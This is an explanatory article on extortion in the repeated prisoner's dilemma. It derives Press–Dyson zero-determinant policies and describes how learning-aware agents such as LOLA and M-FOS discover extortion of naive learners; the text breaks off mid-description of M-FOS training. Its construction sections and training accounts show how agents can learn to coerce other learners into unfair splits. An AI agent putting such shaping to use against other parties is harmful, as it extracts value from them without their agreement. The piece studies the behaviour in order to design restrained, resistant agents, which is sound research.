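# Learned extortion in multi-agent reinforcement learning and how to train agents that resist it

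## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, learning agents and what counts as extortion

In the theory of repeated games, extortion is a strategy to which the opponent's best reply is to accept an unfair share. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can do this with a simple fixed policy. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) presented what they believed to be the first learning algorithm to find such a policy unaided. They worked in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs share an environment and each adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise its own reward.

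### The game, once and repeated

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player R, and mutual defection gives each player P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The dilemma requires T > R > P > S. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns defecting. The most common values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

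A best response is a policy that earns a player as much as possible against the opponent's given policy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. When the game is played once, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player then gets 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

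Repeating the game can sustain cooperation, provided that the players do not know which round is the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round whatever had happened before, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first. When the end is unknown, a player who defects now can lose the opponent's cooperation later. Tit-for-tat, the best-known policy that punishes defection in this way, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. With payoffs of 5/3/1/0, it is a best response to itself if a player values the next round at least two thirds as much as the present one. However, always defecting is also a best response to itself. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the repeated game has infinitely many equilibria,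 some much worse for everyone than others. Equilibrium theory therefore cannot predict how two learning agents will end up playing.

Tit-for-tat became famous through the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but its record is weaker than its reputation. A single mistaken defection between two tit-for-tat players sets off alternating retaliation, which lowers each player's average payoff from 3 to 2.5 a round until another mistake breaks the pattern. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across the whole range of conditions.

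The literature uses three payoff scales, and a score means nothing until the reader knows which one it is on.

| Scale | Temptation (T) | Mutual cooperation (R) | Mutual defection (P) | Sucker (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/3/1/0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0/−1/−2/−3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 2/1/0/−1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Press and Dyson use payoffs of 5/3/1/0, Lu and colleagues use 0/−1/−2/−3, and Meulemans and colleagues use 2/1/0/−1. The last two describe the same game, since subtracting 2 from each of Meulemans and colleagues' payoffs gives Lu and colleagues'. Neither can be shifted or rescaled into 5/3/1/0, where defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, because in the other two scales it gains 1 point against either. Worked examples use 5/3/1/0 unless otherwise stated.

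Researchers also test agents on two other repeated games. In Chicken, each player either swerves or drives straight. Driving straight gives the highest payoff if the other player swerves and the lowest if both drive straight. The payoff for a crash varies widely between papers. Lu and colleagues use −100 for a crash and −1 for swerving alone, while Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, use 0 and 1.

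In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Since one player's gain is always the other's loss, there is no joint surplus to divide unfairly.

### Policies with a one-round memory

A memory-one policy depends only on what both players did in the previous round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round, in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, with the player's own move first. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), always defecting is (0, 0, 0, 0) and always cooperating is (1, 1, 1, 1). Win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round, is (1, 0, 0, 1). Papers on learning agents usually add a fifth probability for the opening move.

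When two memory-one policies meet, each outcome determines the odds of the next, and the four outcomes usually settle into stable long-run frequencies. A player's long-run payoff is the average of R, S, T and P weighted by those frequencies. Take a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, (1, ¼, 1, ¼), which always answers cooperation with cooperation and answers defection with cooperation one time in four. Against an opponent that always defects, a quarter of the rounds are CD and three quarters are DD. The forgiving player averages ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75, and the defector averages ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2. An opponent that always cooperated would average 3.

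Papers on learning agents often use a discounted payoff instead, in which each round counts for a little less than the one before. The usual discount factor in the prisoner's dilemma is 0.96 per round, which gives a player an effective horizon of about 25 rounds. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − 0.96 converts it to points per round, so the results can be compared with the scales above.

Press and Dyson proved that if one player keeps to a fixed memory-one policy in an indefinitely repeated game, then for any opponent, however long its memory, some memory-one opponent would produce exactly the same scores. Four numbers are therefore enough to describe how any opponent affects the scores against that policy. Because the proof requires the policy to stay fixed, it does not cover a player that revises its policy between matches.

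### How agents learn, and why they usually learn to defect

Most learning agents in this literature use some form of policy gradient. The agent's policy depends on parameters, which are either the cooperation probabilities themselves or the weights of a neural network. The agent plays, estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect its payoff, and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that it estimates will increase the payoff. A match is one run of the repeated game. A lifetime is a series of matches, and agents may update their parameters between matches.

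A naive learner is an agent that does this while treating its opponent as fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave the definition that later papers follow. Write θ for the learner's parameters, ω for the opponent's, V(θ, ω) for the learner's expected payoff and α for the step size. After each match the learner sets

θ_new = θ + α · ∇V(θ, ω),

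where the gradient ∇ runs over θ alone. The opponent may be changing its policy just as fast, and may be changing it in response to θ, but neither possibility enters the update.

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners 50 times from random starting policies. The pairs finished with an average of −1.98 a round on the 0/−1/−2/−3 scale, close to the −2 that permanent mutual defection gives. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse into mutual defection in much more capable agents trained only against each other. These agents were sequence models that could read the whole history of a match.

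*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) explains the collapse with a short calculation. When a player cooperates, it loses c and the other player gains b; the 2/1/0/−1 scale is the case b = 2, c = 1. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperates and with probability q after it defects. The difference r = p − q is the opponent's reciprocity. Each extra act of cooperation loses the learner c and gains it b × r on average, so the gradient points towards cooperation only if r exceeds c/b, which is one half on this scale. If p and q are drawn uniformly at random, only one policy in eight is that reciprocal. A typical learner therefore starts against an opponent that reciprocates too little to make cooperation worthwhile, so it cooperates less. If its own reciprocity also shrinks, its opponent has even less reason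 to cooperate.

This is only a tendency. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of 2,500 learners who all played one another, and found that a population with identical step sizes ended in universal defection. When step sizes varied widely, the population reached a forgiving form of tit-for-tat, because slow learners stayed highly reciprocal while the others adjusted, which was enough to make cooperation advantageous.

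The naive update leaves out how the learner's own play affects what the opponent will learn next. Opponent shaping means choosing one's play with that effect in mind. *Cooperative Agents*, a teaching text from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes it as a best response to the opponent's learning algorithm instead of to its current policy. An agent that does this is called learning-aware. It can lead a naive learner out of mutual defection, but the outcome may not be fair.

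### Out-earning, exploiting and extorting

Papers on learning agents often report that one agent "beat" another, which can mean three different things, only one of which is extortion.

Out-earning an opponent, which means finishing with more points, is a poor measure of success in a game where both players can gain. An agent that always defects never finishes behind its opponent, but over ten rounds against tit-for-tat it wins by only 14 points to 9, whereas two tit-for-tat players would earn 30 each. Lee and colleagues trained an agent to maximise its own total payoff and found that it came first in their prisoner's dilemma tournament despite losing six of its eight pairings. They note that tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any opponent.

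Exploiting an opponent means profiting from its mistakes, meaning its failures to play a best response. Defecting against an agent that always cooperates earns 5 a round and leaves the victim with 0, but the victim could raise its payoff to 1 at any time by defecting too. Learners make subtler mistakes because their policies adapt with a delay. Lu and colleagues trained a learning-aware agent against a naive learner and found that, on the 0/−1/−2/−3 scale, the agent averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14. The learner would have got at least −2 by defecting in every round. It did worse because the agent kept switching between rewarding cooperation and simply defecting, and the learner updated its policy in steps too small to keep up.

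An extortion strategy is a policy that keeps the player's gain above the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple, greater than one, of the opponent's gain, even if the opponent makes no mistakes. The multiple is called the extortion factor, χ. Under one of Press and Dyson's policies with χ = 3, an opponent that always defects gets 1, and so does the extortioner. An opponent that always cooperates gets about 1.91, the most that any reply can earn, while the extortioner gets about 3.73. Their gains above 1 are 0.91 and 2.73, a ratio of three to one. The same ratio holds for every other reply, so a naive learner that follows the gradient of its own payoff also raises the extortioner's payoff, by 0.3 for every 0.1 it gains.

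Tit-for-tat is an example of the fair case, χ = 1. Because χ compares gains rather than raw scores, shifting or rescaling the payoffs does not change it.

An extortioner therefore out-earns its opponent whenever the two get more than the mutual-defection payoff, but a lopsided score is not proof of extortion. The −2.14 in Lu and colleagues' experiment, for example, is below the mutual-defection payoff, and a fixed extortion strategy cannot hold an opponent that low. Extortion also needs a different remedy from exploitation. A victim of exploitation needs to play better against its opponent's current policy, whereas a victim of extortion is already doing that and can escape only by accepting a loss now in the hope that the extortioner will change its terms.

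### Two requirements that can conflict

To be safe in this respect, an agent must be both resistant and restrained. It is resistant if no opponent can profit by pressing it towards an unfair split, and restrained if it does not press others, whether through a fixed extortion strategy or by steering their learning. Either property is easy to achieve alone. An agent that always cooperates is perfectly restrained, but an opponent that defects against it earns 5 points a round. An agent that always defects is resistant, but it never earns more than 1 point a round against an opponent that protects itself. A useful agent must have both properties and still earn 3 points a round with a partner that is willing to cooperate.

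An agent that resists extortion gives up some payoff even when resistance works. Tit-for-tat keeps the two players' long-run payoffs equal, while an extortioner with χ = 3 keeps its own gains at three times the other player's. Both conditions can hold only if neither player gains anything, so each gets 1 a round. The extortioner earns nothing by its demand, but the tit-for-tat player also forgoes the extra 0.91 a round it would have earned by giving in. Tit-for-tat also retaliates when a partner defects by accident, even if that partner was not attempting extortion.

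Training can make the conflict worse, because agents that adapt to their opponents can be extorted, and training against such agents can teach extortion. Weis and colleagues trained an agent to identify what kind of opponent it faced and find the best response within a single match, which is useful against opponents with fixed policies. When they froze that agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents trained against naive learners also became extortioners.

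Cooperation between copies of an agent also doesn't show that the agent is restrained. Lee and colleagues' agent cooperated with itself in 99.8% of rounds by the end of a lifetime. Against a naive learner, it ended up cooperating in 16.4% of rounds while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. At those rates the learner earns less than 0.64 points a round, below the 1 point it could have secured by defecting. By the definitions above, this makes the agent's behaviour exploitation and not extortion, but it still fails the requirement of restraint.

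Commercial incentives also discourage restraint. The Cooperative AI Foundation observes that most people and companies, given the choice, would want an assistant that negotiates good deals for them and protects their interests. Such customers are paying partly for resistance to extortion. Restraint mostly benefits the other party, and a buyer who looks only at the agent's earnings may well see it as a defect.

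## How to construct an extortion strategy by hand

Press and Dyson's construction needs only the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes and some elementary algebra. X is the player who designs the policy, and Y is the opponent. X cooperates with probability p₁, p₂, p₃ or p₄ after CC, CD, DC or DD, and Y with probability q₁, q₂, q₃ or q₄. Each player lists its own move first, so X's CD is Y's DC, and Y then cooperates with probability q₃.

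### From four probabilities to a linear relation

The players choose independently, so the probability of each next outcome is the product of two probabilities, one from each player's policy. The rows below give the last outcome and the columns give the next one, both from X's point of view.

| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ | p₁(1 − q₁) | (1 − p₁)q₁ | (1 − p₁)(1 − q₁) |
| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂(1 − q₃) | (1 − p₂)q₃ | (1 − p₂)(1 − q₃) |
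| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃(1 − q₂) | (1 − p₃)q₂ | (1 − p₃)(1 − q₂) |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄(1 − q₄) | (1 − p₄)q₄ | (1 − p₄)(1 − q₄) |

This process is a Markov chain, because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Its stationary distribution v = (v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄) gives the state frequencies that stay the same after another round. X's long-run payoff is s_X = Rv₁ + Sv₂ + Tv₃ + Pv₄, and Y's is s_Y = Rv₁ + Tv₂ + Sv₃ + Pv₄.

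Press and Dyson wrote the payoffs as determinants, which avoids solving for v separately for every pair of policies. A determinant is a number computed from a square table. It stays the same when one column is added to another, and it is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. Press and Dyson subtracted 1 from each diagonal entry of the transition table, replaced the last column with any four numbers f₁ to f₄, and added the first column to the second and the third. This gives the following table.

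| Set by both players | Set by X alone | Set by Y alone | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | f₁ |
| p₂q₃ | p₂ − 1 | q₃ | f₂ |
| p₃q₂ | p₃ | q₂ − 1 | f₃ |
| p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | f₄ |

D(f) denotes the determinant of this table. By Cramer's rule, D(f) is proportional to v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + v₃f₃ + v₄f₄. Dividing D(f) by D(1), the determinant with four 1s in the last column, gives the average of f weighted by v. X's payoff is therefore D(f)/D(1) with f = (R, S, T, P), and Y's is the same expression with f = (R, T, S, P).

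Y has no influence on the second column. Suppose X picks three numbers α, β and γ and chooses its probabilities so that

(p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄) = α(R, S, T, P) + β(R, T, S, P) + γ(1, 1, 1, 1).

If the same combination of payoffs goes into the last column, two columns are equal and the determinant is zero. It follows that

α·s_X + β·s_Y + γ = 0

whatever Y does. This is where zero-determinant (ZD) strategies get their name. The only restriction is that all four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, which rules out many choices of α, β and γ.

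*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a proof without determinants that makes the result easier to understand. The number of times X switches from cooperation to defection and the number of times it switches back can differ by at most one. Over a long match, the two rates are therefore equal. X switches from cooperation to defection with probability 1 − p₁ after CC and 1 − p₂ after CD, and switches back with probability p₃ after DC and p₄ after DD. So v₁(p₁ − 1) + v₂(p₂ − 1) + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄ = 0, and substituting X's chosen probabilities gives the linear relation directly.

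This argument makes no assumption about how Y chooses its moves, so the relation holds even if Y remembers the whole match or changes its policy every round. The argument also covers cases where D(1) is zero and the determinant formula fails. This happens, for example, when two tit-for-tat players meet, because their long-run payoffs depend on their opening moves.

### Fixing the opponent's payoff

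The simplest use of the result is to set α = 0, which removes X's payoff from the relation and leaves Y's payoff equal to a constant. A policy of this kind is an equalizer. With payoffs of 5/3/1/0, X may choose p₁ close to 1 and p₄ close to 0, and must then set

p₂ = 2p₁ − p₄ − 1 and p₃ = (1 − p₁ + 3p₄)/2.

The policy (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1), for example, holds every opponent to an average of exactly 2 points a round. If Y always defects, X cooperates in a quarter of the rounds in the long run, and Y averages ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in two thirds of the rounds, and Y averages ⅔ × 3 = 2. X can set Y's average to any value from 1 to 3 in this way. X cannot fix its own payoff, because the only policy that satisfies the equations for doing so is (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats its opening move forever.

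Press came across these policies by accident while running a computer search for stable strategies, as Press and Dyson (2012) recounted in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, a discussion on the website Edge. The program kept crashing because it relied on a player's own strategy always affecting that player's score, which is false against an equalizer. Dyson worked out the general equations a day after seeing the problem. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, who commented in the same discussion, already knew about equalizers but not about the wider family.

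### Demanding an unfair share

For extortion, X needs the relation s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P), with χ greater than 1. This means setting its column equal to φ times X's gain above P minus χ times Y's gain above P, where φ is a positive scale parameter. Solving for the probabilities gives

- p₁ = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − P)
- p₂ = 1 − φ[(P − S) + χ(T − P)]
- p₃ = φ[(T − P) + χ(P − S)]
- p₄ = 0

In a prisoner's dilemma with S + T > 2P, all four values are valid probabilities as long as 0 < φ ≤ 1/[(P − S) + χ(T − P)]. Some φ satisfies this condition however large the extortion factor χ is. Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, noticed that Press and Dyson's printed formulas scale φ inconsistently. The error has no effect on the three common payoff scales, because P − S is 1 on each.

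With payoffs of 5/3/1/0 the policy becomes

(1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0), with 0 < φ ≤ 1/(4χ + 1).

With χ = 3, each round's score is X's gain above 1 minus three times Y's gain above 1. This gives 2 − 6 = −4 after CC, −1 − 12 = −13 after CD, 4 + 3 = 7 after DC and 0 after DD. The score is negative when X gets less than it demands and positive when X gets more. The extortion policy changes X's move with probability φ times the size of the score. X therefore stops cooperating with probability 4φ after CC and 13φ after CD, starts cooperating with probability 7φ after DC, and keeps defecting after DD because the score is 0.

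The upper limit on φ is 1/13. Press and Dyson took the midpoint of the range, 1/26, which gives (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

Against a full cooperator, only CC and DC can occur. X leaves CC for DC with probability 2/13 and returns with probability 7/26. In the long run it must switch in each direction equally often, so CC occurs in 7/11 of the rounds and DC in 4/11. X earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and Y earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains above 1 are 30/11 and 10/11, which gives the intended ratio of three to one. A different φ would scale both switching probabilities equally and leave the frequencies unchanged, so φ affects only how fast X reacts.

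The same calculation for other opponents gives the following long-run payoffs.

| Opponent of (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | X cooperates in | X earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 7/11 of rounds | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperates at random, half the time | 7/24 of rounds | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always defects | no rounds | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | no rounds | 1 | 1 |
| The same extortion policy | no rounds | 1 | 1 |

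The last two results follow from the linear relations alone. Two extortioners can each gain three times as much as the other only if both gain zero, so they end up like an extortioner and tit-for-tat. The chain shows how this deadlock arises. Neither an extortioner nor tit-for-tat ever cooperates after mutual defection, so once both players defect in the same round, they defect forever. Starting from mutual cooperation, two of these extortioners reach mutual defection after about seven rounds on average, and an extortioner facing tit-for-tat reaches it after about nine.

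### Why an adapting opponent gives in

Press and Dyson's title refers to strategies that "dominate any evolutionary opponent". Here "dominate" means that an opponent that adapts as a naive learner does will drift towards full cooperation and so raise X's payoff to the highest level the policy allows. In game theory, a dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the other player does. Extortion is not dominant in this sense, since it earns only 1 against tit-for-tat.

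Suppose Y starts by always defecting, so that both players get 1 point per round. If Y cooperates once after a mutual defection, it loses 1 point in that round. X then cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and if Y goes back to defecting, X's cooperation lasts two rounds on average. Y can therefore expect 7/13 of a round in which it defects while X cooperates. Such a round gives Y 4 points more than mutual defection, so the expected gain is 2.15 points. Subtracting the point Y lost leaves a net gain of 1.15, so the gradient of Y's payoff points towards cooperation from the start.

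Press and Dyson could not prove that following the gradient would bring Y to its maximum score. They ran simulations with χ = 5, varying how easily Y could change each of its four probabilities. In all ten runs they plotted, and in many more they did not plot, Y reached its maximum score of 1.59 while X reached 3.94.

Chen and Zinger proved a stronger version of the conjecture two years later. They defined an adapting path as any smooth change in Y's policy that keeps raising Y's payoff and stops, after a finite time, only where no small change would raise it further. Against an extortion strategy, every such path ends at the highest payoffs the strategy permits, wherever it starts, so X does not need to know how Y learns. Increasing any of Y's four probabilities never lowers Y's payoff, so Y cannot get stuck at a local peak. Y's final policy may differ from (1, 1, 1, 1), but it leads to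 the same long-run play.

The theorem requires 2P < S + T < 2R, which all three common payoff scales satisfy. Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, showed that its conclusion can fail when this condition doesn't hold. They trained gradient learners against 100 different ZD strategies, some fair and most extortionate, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5/4/3/0, where S + T is less than 2P. Against every strategy, some learners got stuck in mutual defection, about 15 per cent of them on average. With such payoffs, Y loses more from the trial round of cooperation than it gains back.

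Their results for policies that are not exactly ZD matter more for trained agents. At the standard payoffs of 5/3/1/0, they let learners adapt to the fixed policy (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015). A learner that found full cooperation earned 2.57 and the fixed player earned 3.29, but about 61 per cent of learners ended up always defecting, which left them with 1.06 and the fixed player with 0.99. Most of the non-ZD policies they sampled did not trap learners in this way. Still, Chen and Zinger's guarantee may fail when an agent's learned policy only approximates extortion, so it cannot be relied on to predict what the agent's victims will do.

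### The cost of refusing

A victim that understands the situation can instead hold out with tit-for-tat. It then loses 0.91 points a round, while the extortioner loses 3.73 − 1 = 2.73. The extortioner always loses χ times as much as the victim, because χ is the ratio of what they stand to lose. When the victim cooperates fully, its gain above 1 is 10/(2 + 3χ) and the extortioner's is 10χ/(2 + 3χ), which gives the following values.

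| Extortion factor χ | Victim earns by giving in | Extortioner earns | Refusal costs the victim | Refusal costs the extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 3.73 | 0.91 | 2.73 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 3.94 | 0.59 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 1.31 | 4.13 | 0.31 | 3.13 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 4.33 | 0 | 3.33 |

A greedier extortioner loses more if its victim refuses, and it gives the victim less reason to cooperate. Raising χ from 3 to 10 adds only 0.40 to the extortioner's best payoff but cuts the victim's incentive to cooperate by about two thirds.

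Press and Dyson compared this situation to the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who will never meet the proposer again and cares only about money should accept any positive offer. Here X proposes a division by choosing χ, and Y accepts by cooperating or rejects by defecting. Y has a reason to reject only if it believes that X might respond with better terms. Press and Dyson say that a player who believes its opponent can respond this way has a theory of mind.

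Such a player is betting that if it holds out for a while, the extortioner will switch to a fair split of 3 each. If that happens, the player earns 1.09 more per round after the switch than it would have by giving in, so five rounds of fair play make up for the losses from six rounds of refusal. The extortioner also gains by backing down, since its payoff rises from 1 to 3, though successful extortion would have earned it 3.73.

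The bet fails if X never changes its policy. Press and Dyson imagine an extortioner who has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", in which case resistance only lowers Y's payoff. A naive learner never considers the bet, because by definition it treats its opponent as fixed.

### Shulman's objections

The publicity around Press and Dyson's paper went well beyond its theorems. Some commentators took it to show that selfishness beats cooperation, and the writer William Poundstone said in the Edge discussion that "cleverness and unfairness triumph". The mathematician Mike Shulman (2012) argued in a rebuttal, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, that extortion and tit-for-tat succeed in different competitions. Tit-for-tat did well in Axelrod's tournaments by having many high-scoring matches with different partners, whereas extortion wins matches but keeps the two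 players' combined score low.

Shulman pointed to a tournament of about 20 strategies run by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. An extortion strategy with χ = 2 won more matches than any other strategy except always defecting, but only always defecting scored fewer total points. The ZD strategy that did well was a generous one, which accepts the larger share of any loss relative to mutual cooperation. Shulman also noted that tit-for-tat does not yield to an extortioner. It responds by defecting too, as a player who understood the ultimatum might, and goes back to cooperating if the extortioner does.

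Sigmund and Nowak also objected to the word "evolutionary" because, in their view, Press and Dyson's opponents adapt but do not evolve, since evolution happens to populations. If extortion succeeds in a population, it becomes more common. Extortioners then meet one another more often, and their demands earn them nothing in those encounters.

These objections limit where the result applies but don't challenge the mathematics, which Shulman called "simply astounding". As Shulman accepted, extortion works when a player faces one opponent for a long time and that opponent adapts to the player's strategy. A naive learner paired with a fixed policy is such an opponent, so this narrower claim is the one that matters for learning agents.

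### Finite games and discounting

The derivation so far assumes an endless match. In a match of N rounds, the switching argument leaves a small remainder because X may start by cooperating and end by defecting, or the reverse. The expected value of s_X − 1 − χ(s_Y − 1) can therefore differ from zero by up to 1/(φN) points per round. For the example policy, this limit is 26/N, or 0.26 points per round in a match of 100 rounds.

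When later rounds count for less, or the match may end after any round, X can still enforce the relation exactly, but only if the discount factor w is high enough. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2018) derives the adjusted formulas and the minimum values of w. With payoffs of 5/3/1/0, an equalizer needs w to be at least ½.

With discounting, an extortioner's opening move matters. If X cooperated first against an opponent that always defects, X would earn less than 1 and its opponent more, which breaks the extortionate relation, so X must defect first. It must also divide each of its other probabilities by w to make up for the discounting. At the usual w = 0.96, the policy for χ = 3 becomes about (0.881, 0.521, 0.280, 0), and the discounted payoffs against a full cooperator are still 3.73 a round for X and 1.91 for the cooperator.

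After the division, p₁ must not exceed 1, which requires w ≥ (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1). For χ = 3, the minimum w is 9/13, or about 0.69. The minimum is higher for smaller χ, and at w = 0.96 X cannot enforce factors below about 1.11. The opening defection gives X a lead over any cooperator, and a nearly fair extortioner cannot shrink that lead enough to reach its small target ratio.

The limit is strictest for a fair split. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, proved that in the prisoner's dilemma a player can enforce exactly equal payoffs only when the horizon is infinite. Tit-for-tat still comes close at w = 0.96, where its opponent can finish ahead by at most 0.2 points a round. Against the discounted version of the χ = 3 extortioner, it therefore earns at most 1.1 points a round and the extortioner at most 1.3, so refusing extortion still leaves both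 with low payoffs.

Dimou and McAvoy also showed that if any strategy, however complex, can enforce a payoff relation, then so can one that uses only the opponent's last move and the player's own previous probability of cooperating. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can quickly check whether a relation is enforceable and find the lowest discount factor at which it becomes so.

*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) extends Chen and Zinger's theorem to games with discounted payoffs, where an opponent that keeps improving its own payoff still ends up cooperating.

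### Noise

Errors in observing moves also weaken extortion. In *Extortion under Uncertainty*, Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014) studied a game in which each player sees only a signal of the other's move, and the signal is sometimes wrong. They found that X can still force a linear relation between the expected payoffs, but the range of relations X can force shrinks as errors become more frequent.

Noise also removes X's guarantee of never scoring below its opponent. In the noiseless game, an extortioner is safe from a constant defector because it never cooperates after mutual defection. In the noisy game, it sometimes mistakes defection for cooperation and cooperates in response, which the defector exploits. X could avoid this only by giving up the conditional cooperation that gives its opponent a reason to cooperate.

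Hao and colleagues call the remaining form weak extortion. X's gain is still a fixed multiple of Y's, and both do best when Y cooperates fully, with X ahead. However, gains are now measured from a baseline higher than the mutual-defection payoff, and if Y's payoff falls below that baseline, X's falls further. If Y refuses to cooperate, X can therefore end up worse off than Y, which never happens without noise.

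## How trained agents discover extortion

An agent can learn to extort without Press and Dyson's algebra, but it needs an opponent that learns and a training objective that counts the payoffs the agent receives after the opponent has learned. If the opponent cooperates only when the agent gives it a reason to, this objective rewards the agent for providing that reason while giving up as little payoff as possible. The five methods below, developed between 2017 and 2026, all work this way without any instruction to extort.

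### Predicting the opponent's next update

A naive learner follows the gradient of V(θ, ω), its expected payoff given its own parameters θ and the opponent's parameters ω. Foerster and colleagues replaced this target with V(θ, ω + Δω), the agent's payoff after the opponent has made one more naive update, Δω. They named the method LOLA, for learning with opponent-learning awareness. If W(θ, ω) is the opponent's expected payoff and η is its step size, the predicted update is

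Δω = η · ∇_ω W(θ, ω).

For a small update, the agent's payoff afterwards is approximately V(θ, ω) + Δω · ∇_ω V(θ, ω). Differentiating with respect to θ, while treating ∇_ω V as a constant, gives the LOLA rule:

θ_new = θ + α ∇_θ V + αη (∇_ω V)ᵀ ∇_θ∇_ω W.

The term α∇_θ V is the naive update. In the last term, ∇_ω V measures which changes in the opponent's policy would raise the agent's payoff, and the mixed second derivative ∇_θ∇_ω W measures how a change in the agent's policy would alter the direction in which the opponent learns. Their product moves the agent towards policies that steer the opponent's learning in the agent's favour.

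In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA's last term favours reciprocity. Wolfe and Plotkin calculate that, on the 2/1/0/−1 payoff scale, the opponent's gradient towards cooperation is proportional to 2r − 1, where r is the agent's reciprocity. Each extra act of cooperation by the opponent gives the agent 2 points, so the last term raises r. The naive term still favours defection wherever defection gives a higher immediate payoff. An agent that balances the two terms reciprocates only enough to keep the opponent learning to cooperate.

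On the 0/−1/−2/−3 scale, LOLA averaged −1.28 a round against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. Both did better than the −2 of mutual defection, but LOLA's gain was about 1.6 times the learner's. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each, close to full cooperation. Foerster and colleagues also built a second-order version that models its opponent as a LOLA agent instead of a naive learner. It scored −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 that another LOLA agent scored, so they found no sign of an arms race. They warned that an attacker using global search, which isn't confined to small gradient steps, might still exploit LOLA.

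LOLA looks only one update ahead, and looking further ahead makes it more extortionate. Meulemans and colleagues trained pairs of agents with a later version of LOLA that can predict several naive updates in a row. Pairs cooperated when they predicted few updates but earned little when they predicted many. The researchers then fixed a policy from a pair that predicted 20 updates and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner learned to cooperate on unfair terms, which showed that the low-earning agents had been trying to extort each other.

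Their explanation is that each prediction starts from the real opponent's current policy. After one or two simulated updates, the predicted opponent still resembles the real one, which is another LOLA agent and doesn't give in easily. After 20 updates, it has become an ordinary naive learner, so the agent optimises its policy against an opponent that gives in more easily than the real one.

### Treating the opponent's lifetime as one problem

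Lu and colleagues developed M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), a method that does without the formula for the opponent's update. The agent plays a meta-game in which each step is a whole match of the prisoner's dilemma. The state consists of the policies that both players used in the last match. The agent's action is to choose its policy for the next match, using a neural network called the meta-policy, and its reward is its payoff from that match.

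Training repeats the following loop.

1. Give both players random starting policies.
2. Play a match and record the agent's payoff.
3. Let the opponent update its policy by its own learning rule.
4. Feed both players' last policies into the meta-policy, which outputs the agent's next policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 matches, then adjust the meta-policy to increase the agent's total payoff over the lifetime.

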